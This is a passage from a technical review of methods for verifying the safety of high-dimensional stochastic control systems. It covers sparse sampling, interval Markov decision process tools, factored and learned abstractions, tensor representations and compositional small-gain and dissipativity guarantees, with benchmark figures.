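Rust knew of this difficulty and called it the needle in the haystack problem. He had introduced the ceiling on the density as a notational convenience, but Bray (2022), in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”*, shows that the proof needs it. Bray also shows that the ceiling severely restricts the systems when it grows only polynomially with n. The logarithm of the peak density is at least the sum, over all variables, of each variable's expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform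 noise. This divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they are equal. A polynomial ceiling limits the sum to a multiple of log n, so all but about log n of the variables must behave almost exactly like fresh uniform noise, independent of both the past and the action.

The divergence for one vehicle's speed is 0.88. If the ceiling on the density is n², the total divergence of a system with 100 variables can be at most log(10,000), or 9.2, which is enough for ten such speeds. The other 90 variables must be nearly pure noise. A system with 10,000 variables can include only twenty such speeds. Sampling from a distribution better suited to the system doesn't help much. *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density* (Bray, 2021) derives the same log n limit for any sampling density, with that density replacing the uniform noise.

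Bray also proves, by a simpler route, that under the density ceiling Rust's method gives a good estimate for all but an arbitrarily small share of states. Bray sees no practical difference between 100% and 99.9999% of states. That may be fair for economic models, but for safety it depends on where the states with bad estimates are, because a high-dimensional system spends its time in a tiny part of the volume. With sixteen of the speeds above, the next state falls within two standard deviations of its mean on every axis about half the time, and that region takes up less than 0.0001% of the volume.

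In the abstract of a talk titled *Randomness Does Not Break the Curse of Dimensionality Unless the Dynamic Program Is Trivial*, Bray argues against counting randomness as a remedy at all. This claim goes further than the proof, which concerns Rust's algorithm. Other randomized algorithms have different weaknesses.

### Looking ahead from one state

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) estimates values only for states reached by sampling from the current state, not for every state. It assumes only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state. The algorithm tries every action several times from the current state, then does the same from each state it reaches, building a tree out to the horizon. Working back from the leaves, it averages over the samples for each action and keeps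 the value of the best action at each state. The system takes the best action at the root, and the algorithm starts again from the next state.

The samples come from the true kernel, so they all fall in relevant parts of the space. The sampled tree covers only a vanishing fraction of the possible futures, but that is enough to find a near-optimal action. Kearns and colleagues stress that the running time doesn't depend on the number of states, but it is exponential in the horizon.

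With two actions and 100 samples of each, every state in the tree has 200 successors, and a tree of depth T has about 200ᵀ leaves. The table compares this with T backward steps on a flat grid with 8 cells per axis and the same two actions.

| Steps T | Sampled tree, any n | Flat grid, n = 6 | Flat grid, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹¹ | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
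| 10 | 1 × 10²³ | 1 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 30 | 1 × 10⁶⁹ | 4 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹⁹ |

For three steps the tree is easily the better method, and it would remain so with a thousand variables if the simulator could handle them. At thirty steps, the time limit in the loading-bay problem, it is infeasible. A designer can shorten the horizon by making each decision last longer, but the controller can then change its action less often. Like Rust's method, the tree gives an estimate that is probably close, and it covers only one starting state.

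The tree, which grows exponentially with the horizon, is needed only because the algorithm has to compare the actions the system could take. If the policy is fixed, each simulated future is a single path, and repeated simulation estimates the policy's success probability with computation that grows only in proportion to the horizon.

### Short descriptions and long computations

When a model is a set of equations that fits on a page, an algorithm can read the equations and isn't limited to testing points. The adversary argument of Chow and Tsitsiklis no longer applies, because it relies on placing a leak where the algorithm has not tested. Lower bounds for such models should count the computation needed to solve the problem from the equations, not the number of lookups.

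In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis note that when a finite model is written out in full, known methods find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the model's size. They also prove that the problem is P-complete, so highly parallel computers are unlikely to solve it much faster. A graphics processor can update all cells of one backward step at once, but the steps probably still have to run one after another. If the controller sees only part of the state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and researchers believe that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

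But "polynomial in the size of the model" means polynomial in the number of states. Rust points out that the same problem is exponential in the number of variables. Thirty on/off switches have about a billion possible states, even though the rule for each switch may fit on one line.

The short rules don't always make a faster algorithm possible, as a small construction shows. Take n switches and a logical formula made up of many clauses, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". The controller sets one switch in each of the first n steps. Then one variable per clause turns on if that clause is true, and a chain of further variables combines the results, so that an alarm goes off at the end only if every clause is true. Each variable's rule involves at most three other variables, except that the switches' rules also use the time and the controller's action. The description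 is about as long as the formula.

The highest alarm probability that any policy can achieve is 1 if some setting of the switches makes the formula true, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that could estimate this probability even to within 0.4 would therefore decide whether an arbitrary formula can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard NP-complete problem, and no known algorithm for it avoids exponential time in the worst case. Sparse sampling also takes exponential time here, because the horizon is longer than n and its tree has more than 2ⁿ leaves.

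Suppose instead that coin tosses set the switches. The alarm probability is then the fraction of settings that make the formula true, and simulation estimates it well. But simulation can't distinguish a probability of zero from one of 2⁻ⁿ, so anyone who must know that failure is impossible still has to solve the satisfiability problem. This isn't necessary if a failure probability of one in a thousand is acceptable.

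This makes the guarantee for every policy the harder one to compute, because the analysis has to find the worst sequence of actions, which in the construction requires solving the formula.

### Worst cases and particular systems

Each of these results shows that for every algorithm in some family, there is a system on which it fails or takes too long. No single system is hard for every algorithm, because a program that just prints the right answer for that system is fast, although finding that program may be hard. A lower bound therefore applies to methods meant to work on the whole class of systems, and does not determine how hard it is to verify one particular system, such as a docking spacecraft.

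The classes are also very wide. Chow and Tsitsiklis allow any density that doesn't change too fast, even one with a pattern of pyramids that no physical process would produce. They expect a smaller exponent if the density's higher derivatives are bounded too. Normally distributed noise is smooth in this sense, though the derivatives become large when the noise is small. Some narrower classes avoid the curse of dimensionality. Rust's example is the linear-quadratic problem, where the next state is a linear function of the state and action and the cost is quadratic. Its value function is also quadratic, so an algorithm only has to find the coefficients, about five thousand for 100 state variables.

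Each way of avoiding the grid relies on real systems having some structure that the worst cases lack. Factored storage relies on noise that affects each variable separately. Methods that verify a system in parts require the parts to interact only weakly. Compression works if a few combinations of variables account for most of the behaviour that matters, and a certificate function helps if some fairly simple function separates safe behaviour from unsafe. An engineer can check whether a given system has each kind of structure, and a method that works on six variables because of such structure may work on sixty if the structure is still there.

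The alarm construction shows that small tables alone do not make a problem tractable. Its variables have short rules with few inputs, which is the form that factored storage exploits, yet the problem is still intractable in general. Short rules make the model easy to store, but whether they make it easy to solve depends on how the variables interact over many steps.

The parts of a physical system often affect each other only mildly, because friction and distance weaken their interactions. This is much less reliably true of software, where a single bit can change everything that follows. A neural network can compute any logical formula, so a learned world model can in principle contain the hard cases. A model that predicts what computer programs do would have to contain some of them.

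## Benchmark experiments with dense and factored grids

It takes experiments to show whether ordinary engineering systems have enough structure to avoid the worst cases. Researchers often advertise a tool by the number of state variables it can handle, but that number means little by itself. Any tool can handle fourteen variables if it cuts each range in half, and the resulting bound may be useless. To judge a result, readers also need the number of cells per axis, the memory, the running time and the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

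### Flat models on many processors

*IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that builds and solves flat interval models in parallel on CPUs or GPUs. For each combination of starting cell, input and destination cell, the tool runs two numerical searches over the points in the starting cell. One finds the highest probability of moving to the destination, which is the upper bound, and the other finds the lowest, which is the lower bound. The searches are independent, so a thousand threads finish them in roughly a thousandth of the time. The tool can also compute the upper bounds first and skip the second search wherever the upper bound is zero, since the lower bound must then be zero too.

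IMPaCT also handles problems without a time limit, for which it is hard to know when to stop the backward recursion. It runs the recursion twice, doubling the work, with every undecided state starting at 0 in the first run and at 1 in the second. For the slow approach to the loading bay, the first run gives the same 0.3, 0.48 and 0.588 as before and keeps rising. The second gives 0.9, 0.84 and 0.804 and keeps falling. The true value of 0.75 always lies between the two results, and the tool stops once they are close enough.

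Wooding and Lavaei list test cases with two, three, five, seven and fourteen variables. IMPaCT stores its probabilities as full matrices, which limits how fine the grids can be. By the storage formula for flat models, a terabyte of memory can hold about 250,000 cells if there is only one action. That allows about six cells per axis for seven variables, but only 2.4 for fourteen.

Two cells per axis can be enough if the system is easy. Suppose fourteen variables must each stay between −1 and 1, and at every step each shrinks to 70% of its value and then gets independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even at the edge of the range, a variable has only about a 0.001 probability of leaving it in one step. Two cells per axis are therefore enough to prove that all fourteen variables stay in range for ten steps with a probability of at least 0.83. But fourteen separate one-variable calculations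 would prove the same thing, because the number of variables measures difficulty only if the variables interact.

### The ARCH competition

The field's main common test is a friendly competition at the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH), whose organizers publish the code behind the results. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 edition for stochastic models, held after a year without one. It lists 17 tools and 12 benchmarks.

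The benchmarks have between one and fifty continuous variables, but the tools often solve smaller versions. The organizers added variants that reduce the patrol robot from four variables to two, the autonomous vehicle from seven to three and the building automation system from seven to one, because tools that divide the state space into cells often struggle with the full versions. The fifty-variable benchmark is a chain of integrators, in which each variable drives the next. In 2025, IMPaCT solved a two-variable version of it.

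Among IMPaCT's anaesthesia and building runs, the largest grid was for the anaesthesia benchmark, which uses three variables to model the drug concentration in a patient. The grid had 21 × 11 × 11 cells and 16 inputs. The two probability matrices took 775 MB each. On a desktop processor, IMPaCT needed about a minute to build them and under four seconds to solve the problem for ten steps. For a four-variable version of the building benchmark, with 1,225 cells and four inputs, the matrices took 48 MB each, and the whole run took about nine seconds.

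Abate and colleagues give no success probabilities for these two runs. Mathiesen and colleagues also ran IMPaCT on the four-variable building, with the same number of cells (five along two of the axes and seven along the other two) and a horizon of ten steps. Averaged over the starting cells, the guaranteed probability of keeping the temperatures in range was 0.174, and the gap between the bounds was 0.824. The bounds can therefore be nearly vacuous even for a problem that takes seconds to solve.

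In the same competition, the tool PRoTECT, which uses certificate functions and no grid, reports a safety probability of at least 0.999 for the four-variable building after 2.2 seconds. But the starting states printed with the result lie outside the state space. Two of the temperatures start between 8 and 10 degrees, while the state space for them runs from 29 to 36. This may be a copying error, since the anaesthesia benchmark uses the same starting range, but the result can't be taken at face value until it is corrected.

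The 2025 edition also includes a lane change by two autonomous cars, each with five continuous variables. A specialized simulation method estimated collision probabilities from 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ down to 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, depending on how close the cars had to be to notice each other. Ordinary simulation estimated zero for the three rarest cases. Neither method gives sound bounds.

### Storing one table per variable

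A flat model stores probability bounds for every destination cell separately. If the noise is independent across variables, most of these bounds are redundant. For a vehicle with one speed along the track and one across it, each affected by its own wind, the probability of landing in a given cell is the product of the probabilities that each speed lands in its range. A factored model can therefore store bounds for each speed separately and multiply them when needed.

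Mathiesen and colleagues call this an *orthogonally decoupled IMDP*. It is a factored model, with one table of lower and upper bounds per variable for each starting cell and action. With n variables and |S| cells in all, each axis has |S|^(1/n) cells, so the storage is

2 |S| |A| n |S|^(1/n),

compared with 2|S|²|A| for a flat model. With six variables and eight cells per axis, a flat model stores bounds for 262,144 destinations per starting cell, and a factored model for 48. In general the saving is a factor of kⁿ⁻¹/n for k cells per axis, so it grows exponentially with the number of variables.

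The dynamics may be coupled, since only the noise has to be independent. The expected value of each variable can depend on the whole current state and the action. This condition covers any linear or nonlinear system with independent normal noise on each variable.

Factoring also tightens the bounds by taking options away from the adversary. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and each steps towards the north or south wall. They collide if they choose the same wall. Each steps north with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on where it stands in its cell, and the two steps are independent.

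A flat model has four outcomes, and multiplying the bounds gives each a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. The adversary gives the two safe outcomes 0.16 each and puts the remaining 0.68 on the two collisions, so the guaranteed chance of passing safely is 0.32. Independent robots could not behave this way, because their steps would have to be correlated. In the factored model, the worst case is that each robot steps north with probability 0.6, so the chance of passing safely is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

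Mathiesen and colleagues prove that the factored set of distributions always lies inside the flat set that results from multiplying the bounds.

### Solving one coordinate at a time

The worst case is harder to find in a factored model because the adversary chooses several probabilities that the model multiplies together, and the greedy rule for flat intervals doesn't apply to products. Mathiesen and colleagues describe finding the worst case exactly and efficiently as an open problem, and they compute a lower bound on it.

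The calculation fixes the outcome of every variable except the last. In the robot example, suppose the first robot has stepped north. The pair is safe only if the second steps south, and the worst-case probability of that is 0.4. If the first has stepped south, the worst-case probability that the second steps north is also 0.4. The calculation then averages these two values over the first robot's step, using that robot's worst-case probabilities, and gets 0.40.

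This is below the true worst case of 0.48 because the second robot's probabilities may now depend on what the first has done. It is still better than the flat model's 0.32 because the second robot must stay within its own interval each time. Mathiesen and colleagues prove that the recursive value is never above the true worst case of the factored model, so it is sound, and never below the value that a flat model gives after multiplying the bounds.

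With n variables, the procedure starts from the full table of values for the destination cells. For every combination of the first n − 1 coordinates, it applies the greedy rule along the last axis and replaces the row with one number. It repeats this along each remaining axis until a single number is left. For six variables with eight cells per axis, it solves 32,768 small problems, then 4,096, and so on down to one, or 37,449 in all for each starting cell and action. Each problem involves sorting only about eight values.

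The procedure still visits every destination cell, so the time for one backward step grows as |S|²|A| times the logarithm of the number of cells per axis. For a flat model, the last factor is the logarithm of |S|, which is n times as large. Factoring therefore reduces storage exponentially but saves at most a factor of n in time.

### When the noise is not independent

A shared gust would invalidate the robot calculation. Suppose each robot steps north half the time, but a single gust determines both moves, so they always choose the same wall and collide. Each robot's own probability still lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the factored model guarantees a safe passage with probability 0.40, although the true probability is zero.

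*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) proves that widening the intervals cannot fix this. If the true probabilities over the cells are not products, no set of product distributions contains them. This condition applies only at the resolution of the grid, so two variables may depend on each other within their cells, as long as the probability of landing in each pair of cells is the product of the probabilities of landing in each cell.

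A change of coordinates can sometimes make the noise independent across variables, as it can for two correlated normal disturbances, but the target and unsafe sets may then no longer line up with the axes. Mathiesen and colleagues also allow mixtures, where the noise comes from one of several normal distributions chosen at random, each with independent noise across variables. The tool keeps a factored model for each distribution. On a test system with two variables of 40 cells each, it used 4.5 MB and took less than a tenth of a second. The average lower bound was 0.411, with an average gap of 0.283. Such mixtures can approximate any distribution, but a close approximation may need many components, and a sound bound would have to account for the remaining error. Whether a learned world model has independent noise depends on how its designers built it.

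### Results with factored models

Mathiesen and colleagues tested their method over a ten-step horizon, using twelve cores of a supercomputer node with 200 GB of memory. The table gives averages over all starting cells outside the target and unsafe sets. The time includes both building and solving the model.

| System | Variables | Cells per axis | Actions | Memory | Time | Lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
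| Car parking | 2 | 40, 40 | 9 | 19 MB | 0.3 s | 0.269 | 0.389 |
| Steered car, learned model | 3 | 80, 16, 20 | 7 | 352 MB | 33 s | 0.362 | 0.346 |
| Building automation | 4 | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 4 | 3 MB | 0.3 s | 0.263 | 0.734 |
| Cartpole, neural network | 4 | 20, 20, 24, 20 | 2 | 611 MB | 787 s | 0.004 | 0.763 |
| Linear system | 6 | 8 | 1 | 237 MB | 369 s | 0.958 | 0.042 |
| Linear system | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2.3 GB | 13,970 s | 0.952 | 0.048 |

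The main results are for six and seven variables, where flat storage would need 1.1 TB and 70.4 TB. The flat tools ran out of memory or exceeded the 24-hour limit, while the factored models fit in a laptop's memory.

But these two systems are also the easiest in the table. There is no action to choose, and the task is only to keep every variable between −1 and 1. At each step, a variable becomes 70% of its value minus 10% of its neighbour's, plus noise. The system therefore tends to return to the middle, much like the fourteen-variable example above. The upper bound is about 0.9999, so the calculation confirms with a coarse grid that a very stable system is very likely to stay within the limits.

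The experiment probably used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, although the article gives a normal distribution with covariance 0.1, which means a standard deviation of about 0.32. With that much noise, more than a fifth of runs from random starting points in the six-variable system would leave the safe region at the first step, so an average bound of 0.958 could not be sound. The result does fit a standard deviation of 0.1.

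The cartpole is the benchmark closest to a world model. A pole stands on a moving cart, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units predicts the next position, speed, angle and angular speed. Even with 192,000 cells, the average lower bound is vacuous at 0.004. The average upper bound is about 0.77, so the true average could be almost anywhere in between. At least one starting cell has a lower bound above 0.4. The average lower bound may be low partly because the true value is low in some starting cells, where the pole already rotates at up to 34 radians per second. But the cells are also 3.4 units wide in both speeds, which gives the adversary a lot of freedom.

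On the same cells, a flat method gave an average lower bound of 0.000 for the cartpole. It took almost twelve hours to build its model, compared with four minutes for the factored method, but then solved it in under 4 seconds, compared with 551 seconds. It used only about 2.6 times as much memory as the factored method, far less than full matrices would need, so it evidently skipped destinations that the system practically never reaches. The recursive procedure goes through all combinations of destinations. Skipping the unreachable ones along each axis would help it too, but would lower only the base of the exponential, not the exponent.

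In the building benchmark, factoring raised the average lower bound to 0.263 from the same 1,225 cells, compared with 0.090 for the flat method and 0.174 for IMPaCT, though 0.263 is still a weak guarantee.

Factored interval models don't always use the least memory. On the parking problem, they used about as much as SySCoRe for an average error of 0.02 to 0.03. At higher accuracy, they used more. They needed 938 MB for an error of 0.007, while SySCoRe needed 115 MB for an error of 0.006.

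### Learning the tables from observations

The methods described so far require the system's equations, but Nazeri and colleagues build a factored model from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an input and the next state. They assume independent noise and a known Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast each variable of the next state changes with the current state and input.

Suppose a recorded vehicle starts at 3.4 m/s, in the cell from 3 to 4 m/s, and its next speed is 2.5 m/s. No point of the cell is more than 0.6 m/s from 3.4, so with a Lipschitz constant of 1, a vehicle starting anywhere in the cell and meeting the same wind would have a next speed within 0.6 m/s of 2.5, or between 1.9 and 3.1 m/s. As with the pieces in noise partitioning, the tool counts a range towards a destination cell's lower bound only if the range lies entirely inside the cell. This range touches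 three cells and lies inside none of them. With a Lipschitz constant of 1 and equal cells, a range is never narrower than a cell, so the lower bounds are practically always zero and only the upper bounds constrain the adversary.

Because the sample is finite, the tool then widens both counts with Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for bounding an unknown probability from a number of successes. It divides the permitted chance of error among all the bounds in the model. With the settings in the experiments, the bounds are all correct together with probability at least 95%. If such a model gives a guarantee of 0.87, the controller succeeds with probability at least 0.87, unless the sample was unusually unrepresentative.

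The next table gives the lower bound from a single starting state, with 25,000 samples for each cell-action pair. Nazeri and colleagues ran the experiments on a laptop-class processor with 18 GB of memory.

| System | Variables | Cells per axis | Memory, flat | Memory, factored | Lower bound, flat | Lower bound, factored | Building time, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 51 | 32 MB | 11 MB | 0.996 | 0.997 | 36 s |
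| Pendulum | 2 | 200 | 162 MB | 35 MB | 0.893 | 0.908 | 97 s |
| Mountain car | 2 | 500 | 369 MB | 140 MB | 0.888 | 0.902 | 558 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 50 | 6.2 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.861 | 0.922 | 1,017 s |
| Planar robot | 4 | 30 | 80 GB | 3.4 GB | out of memory | 0.868 | 8,221 s |

Factoring helps more when data are scarce. With 1,000 samples per combination, the guarantee for the unicycle was 0.268 with the factored model and 0.0009 with the flat one. Nazeri and colleagues leave out the time for solving the models because they say it depends on the solver, but solving took almost all of the time in the six- and seven-variable experiments.

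The bounds are tighter partly because a factored model has fewer probabilities to estimate, so each can take a larger share of the permitted error. This effect is modest because the number of samples needed depends only on the logarithm of the number of bounds. For the planar robot, the flat model has about 12 trillion bounds and the factored one fewer than two billion, but by the article's formula, the factored model needs only about a quarter fewer samples for the same precision. Factoring helps more directly by requiring a range to fit inside a destination interval along one axis at a time instead of all axes at once.

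The amount of data needed also grows with the size of the grid. The planar robot's grid has 810,000 cells and the robot has nine actions, so 25,000 samples for each cell-action pair come to about 180 billion transitions. A simulator can produce them in a couple of hours. A real robot that makes one move per second, as this one does, would need almost 5,800 years.

Learning from data also weakens guarantees over long horizons. No finite sample can prove that a transition is impossible, so every upper bound is above zero and the adversary can always move a little probability into the unsafe set. Nazeri and colleagues prove that the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is therefore zero, for every controller and any amount of data, even if the real system is almost perfectly safe. Guarantees over finite horizons weaken too. For the planar robot's grid and 25,000 samples, the upper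 bound on the probability of an event that never occurred is about 0.001. If the adversary can push each of the four variables out of range with that probability at every step, the guarantee over 30 steps cannot exceed about 0.89. The remedy is extra knowledge that rules out some transitions, such as a limit on the size of the noise.

### Recording which variables matter

The factored models above still keep a set of tables for each of the kⁿ starting cells. A *dynamic Bayesian network* removes most of these tables. It consists of a diagram showing which present variables influence each next variable, and one table per next variable. Each table needs rows only for the combinations of values of the present variables that influence its next variable.

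In the seven-variable linear system, each variable depends only on itself and one neighbour, so each variable's table needs 64 rows. The seven tables would take about 65 KB, compared with the 2.3 GB that Mathiesen and colleagues used. Tables for a hundred such variables would take less than a megabyte.

Verification researchers have used such networks since at least 2015, when *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* applied them to the task of staying in a safe set for a finite time. The paper computed exact probabilities from a known model and bounded the error separately. Nazeri and colleagues include the diagram in their definition of a factored model, but their experiments assume that every variable influences every other. They leave models with fewer dependencies to future work.

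Factoring the grid would greatly reduce the data needed for the planar robot. Its position and speed along one direction depend only on each other and on the acceleration in that direction, so each direction has 2,700 combinations of position, speed and acceleration, instead of the dense grid's 7.29 million combinations of cell and action. Each recorded move provides a sample for both directions, so collecting 25,000 samples per combination would take about 68 million moves, or a little over two years at one per second.

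Learning methods for factored models also exist for systems that are already finite. Nazeri and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, whose method learns bounds for each variable from observed transitions and guarantees a policy's performance with high confidence. Continuous systems are harder because the bounds must also cover every point in each cell.

### The list of values

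These storage savings do not shrink the list of values, which has one entry per cell and quickly becomes the bottleneck. Solving the six-variable linear system took 360 seconds, and solving the seven-variable one took 13,904 seconds, or 38.6 times as long. The rows for eight, nine and ten variables in the table below are extrapolated, assuming the same processors, eight cells per axis and the same growth factor, with storage calculated from the formula for factored models.

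| Variables | Storage | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 237 MB | 6 minutes |
| 7 | 2.3 GB | 3.9 hours |
| 8 | about 19 GB | about 6 days |
| 9 | about 170 GB | about 8 months |
| 10 | about 1.5 TB | about 25 years |

The extrapolation uses only two data points. The theoretical growth factor is higher, about 64 per variable, because each added variable multiplies both the number of starting cells and the number of destination cells by eight. At that rate, ten variables would take over a century.

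Faster hardware raises the limit only slightly. IMPaCT and the Julia package IntervalMDP.jl can both run value iteration on graphics cards, although Mathiesen and colleagues, who used IntervalMDP.jl, ran all their experiments on ordinary processors. If a graphics card or a cluster were a thousand times faster, the ten-variable problem would take about nine days, but twelve variables, as many as an aircraft has, would take about 38 years. AMYTISS, which also runs on graphics cards, can recompute the transition probabilities as needed instead of storing them. This saves memory but adds computing time, which is already the scarcer resource in high dimensions.

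A compact transition model would help more if the value function were compact too, as it is in the simplest case. If n variables evolve without influencing each other and the task is only to keep each in its own range, the probability of success is the product of n one-variable probabilities at every step. The value function for a hundred variables with eight cells each can then be stored as 800 numbers.

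Coupling destroys this product form. In the linear system, each next variable depends on two present ones. One step before the end, the probability of success is still a product, with each factor depending on a pair of neighbouring variables. One step earlier, it is no longer a product, because neighbouring factors share a variable whose next value is uncertain, and the average over that value can't be split into separate factors.

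A *low-rank tensor* representation allows a few products instead of one. It writes the value function as a sum,

V(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ Σᵣ vᵣ₁(x₁) vᵣ₂(x₂) ⋯ vᵣₙ(xₙ),

where r runs over R terms and each vᵣᵢ is a short list with one number per cell of axis i. This takes R × n × k numbers. With 10 variables, 8 cells per axis and 100 terms, that is 8,000 numbers instead of 1.07 billion.

The method works if the number of terms, R, stays small, which depends on both the dynamics and the task. When the variables evolve separately, a backward step averages each short list along its own axis and leaves the number of terms unchanged. Coupling between variables adds terms, as does a task that ties variables together. For example, requiring two vehicles to be in different cells takes as many terms as there are cells along the axis. Even a reach-avoid problem with a box-shaped target inside a larger safe box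 can double the number of terms at every backward step, because the target cells need separate treatment. Over 30 steps, a single term can grow to two billion.

The algorithm therefore has to discard small terms as it runs, and a sound bound has to account for them. Dropping a term changes the value at any cell by at most the product of the largest absolute entries in the term's n lists. The algorithm can compute this product quickly without visiting the cells, and subtracting it keeps the lower bound valid. Averaging never enlarges an error, so the losses add up over the steps, and the bound stays useful only if the discarded terms are very small.

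Choosing the best action for every joint cell can also produce a value function that needs a huge number of terms. If each variable or agent instead chooses its action from its own state alone, the value function remains a sum of products, but the guarantee then covers only policies of this kind, and the best of them may be worse than the best joint policy. Interval probabilities raise a similar difficulty because the greedy rule sorts the destinations along one axis by value, and their order can change with the other coordinates.

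Teams of robots are a natural application, because each robot often moves under its own equations with its own noise, and only the task connects them. Nazeri and colleagues cite a robust tensor-based method for such systems by Wang, Liu, Sun and Haesaert (2026). A single machine whose parts all act on each other is a much less promising application.

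## Guarantees built from subsystems

A building with a thousand heated rooms has a thousand state variables, but each room exchanges heat only with the rooms next to it. A verifier can therefore build a small model of each room, bound how much the neighbouring rooms can affect it, and combine the results. Such a compositional method never builds the joint state space, whereas factored transition tables still keep a value for every cell of it.

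Suppose a system has 100 variables, divided into 50 parts of two, and each part also depends on one variable from a neighbouring part. With eight cells per axis, a part has 64 cells, and a flat interval model of it needs a separate table for each of the eight values of the neighbour's variable. These tables take about 0.5 MB per part, or 26 MB for all 50, while the joint grid would have 8¹⁰⁰ cells. Storage grows in proportion to the number of parts, and exponentially only with the number of variables in the largest part, including the outside variables that influence it.

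To analyse one room, the verifier assumes that its neighbours stay in their permitted range, say 19 to 21 degrees. This assumption is valid even though it is part of what needs proving, because if any room ever leaves the range, some room must leave first, and until then all its neighbours were in range. The verifier therefore only has to bound, for each room, the probability that it leaves while its neighbours are still in range, however their temperatures vary within it. The sum of these bounds is an upper bound on the probability that any room in the building leaves the range.

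### Loops that damp out

Abolfazl Lavaei, Sadegh Soudjani and Majid Zamani have developed a related approach in a series of articles. They compare each part with its own finite model, bound the mismatch, and then check whether the mismatches stay small when the parts are connected.

Suppose two connected parts each have a finite model that is slightly wrong. At each step, a part's error becomes half its previous value plus a tenth of the other part's error. If the other part's error stayed at 1, this part's error would settle at 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. This number is the part's *gain*. An error passed from one part to the other and back is multiplied by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it dies out. If each part instead picked up 0.7 of the other's error, both gains would be 1.4, and an error would come back almost twice as large.

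The *small-gain condition* generalises this to any network. Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Compositional (In)Finite Abstractions for Large-Scale Interconnected Stochastic Systems*, measure the mismatch of part i by a function Sᵢ of the real and the model state, such as their squared distance. They require that the expected mismatch after one step is at most the largest of four quantities: a shrunken version of the present mismatch, a term that depends on the neighbours' mismatch, a term for the control input and a constant for the rounding to grid points. The first two give gain functions κᵢᵢ and κᵢⱼ. The condition is that for every loop of parts i₁, i₂, …, iᵣ and back to i₁,

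κᵢ₁ᵢ₂(κᵢ₂ᵢ₃(… κᵢᵣᵢ₁(s) …)) < s for every s > 0.

When the gains are plain multipliers, their product around every loop must be below 1. One subsystem can strongly influence another if weaker influences elsewhere in the loop keep the product below 1.

### Storage and supply

Small-gain reasoning uses the size of each influence but not its sign. In the example with a coupling of 0.7, suppose that part 1 adds 0.7 of part 2's error to its own, while part 2 subtracts 0.7 of part 1's error. If the current errors are e₁ and e₂, the next errors are 0.5e₁ + 0.7e₂ and 0.5e₂ − 0.7e₁. When these are squared and added, the cross terms cancel and leave 0.74(e₁² + e₂²), so the sum of squared errors shrinks by 26% at every step even though the small-gain test fails.

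*Dissipativity* builds on this cancellation. The idea comes from the physics of energy: each part has a store, connections supply it or drain it, and the whole network is stable if the connections don't supply more than they drain. Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani (2019), in *Compositional Abstraction of Large-Scale Stochastic Systems*, use a storage function Vᵢ that measures the mismatch between part i and its finite model. Leaving out the control term, they require

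expected change in Vᵢ ≤ −κᵢ(Vᵢ) + ψᵢ + zᵢᵀ Xᵢ zᵢ.

Here κᵢ(Vᵢ) is the amount that drains away, ψᵢ is the rounding error, and zᵢ lists the mismatch in the influences that part i receives and in its own state. The matrix Xᵢ determines how much mismatch the connections supply. If G is the matrix that describes which part influences which, the supplies balance when

[G; I]ᵀ X [G; I] ≤ 0,

where I is the identity matrix and X combines all the Xᵢ, each with a positive weight. A computer can check this matrix inequality. For some connection patterns it holds however many parts there are, and Lavaei and colleagues mention communication networks, flexible robot joints and power generators as examples.

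The same article covers parts that are unstable on their own. In its four-part example, one part multiplies its state by 1.02 at every step, so any error in it would grow. With the influence of its neighbours, the multiplier over two steps is 0.89, so the method analyses the system two steps at a time. As a result, the controller can act only at every second step, and the guarantee holds only at even steps.

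The savings in memory are enormous. The table gives the figures for that example, with 125 cells for each part's single variable.

| Part | Values of neighbours' influence | Control inputs | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | none | 0.06 GB | 9 s |
| 2 | 465 | none | 0.06 GB | 7 s |
| 3 | 510 | 75 | 4.8 GB | 43 s |
| 4 | 715 | 75 | 6.7 GB | 65 s |
| Joint model | – | 75 × 75 | 2.7 × 10¹² GB | – |

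A part's inputs account for most of the memory its model needs. Part 4 has only 125 states, but its model needs a table for every combination of 715 influences and 75 controls.

The savings are large, but the guarantee is weak. With probability at least 90%, the network and its model stay within 0.5 of each other at the even steps up to step 14, but 0.5 is also the full width of each variable's range in this example. In a separate safety test on the same kind of network, the method also gave lower safety probabilities than composition by dynamic Bayesian networks, mainly because it restricts when the controller may act. It does better when noise is small, because the error bound of the Bayesian-network method grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

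### A thousand rooms

The 2018 article's main example is a ring of 1,000 rooms, each with one temperature, over 100 steps. In one step, a room keeps at most 40% of its temperature and takes 10% from each of its two neighbours. The rest comes from the heater and the outside air, which is at −1 degrees. Lavaei and colleagues divide the range between 19 and 21 degrees into cells 0.005 degrees wide, which makes 400 cells per room. A joint grid for all the rooms would have 400¹⁰⁰⁰ cells.

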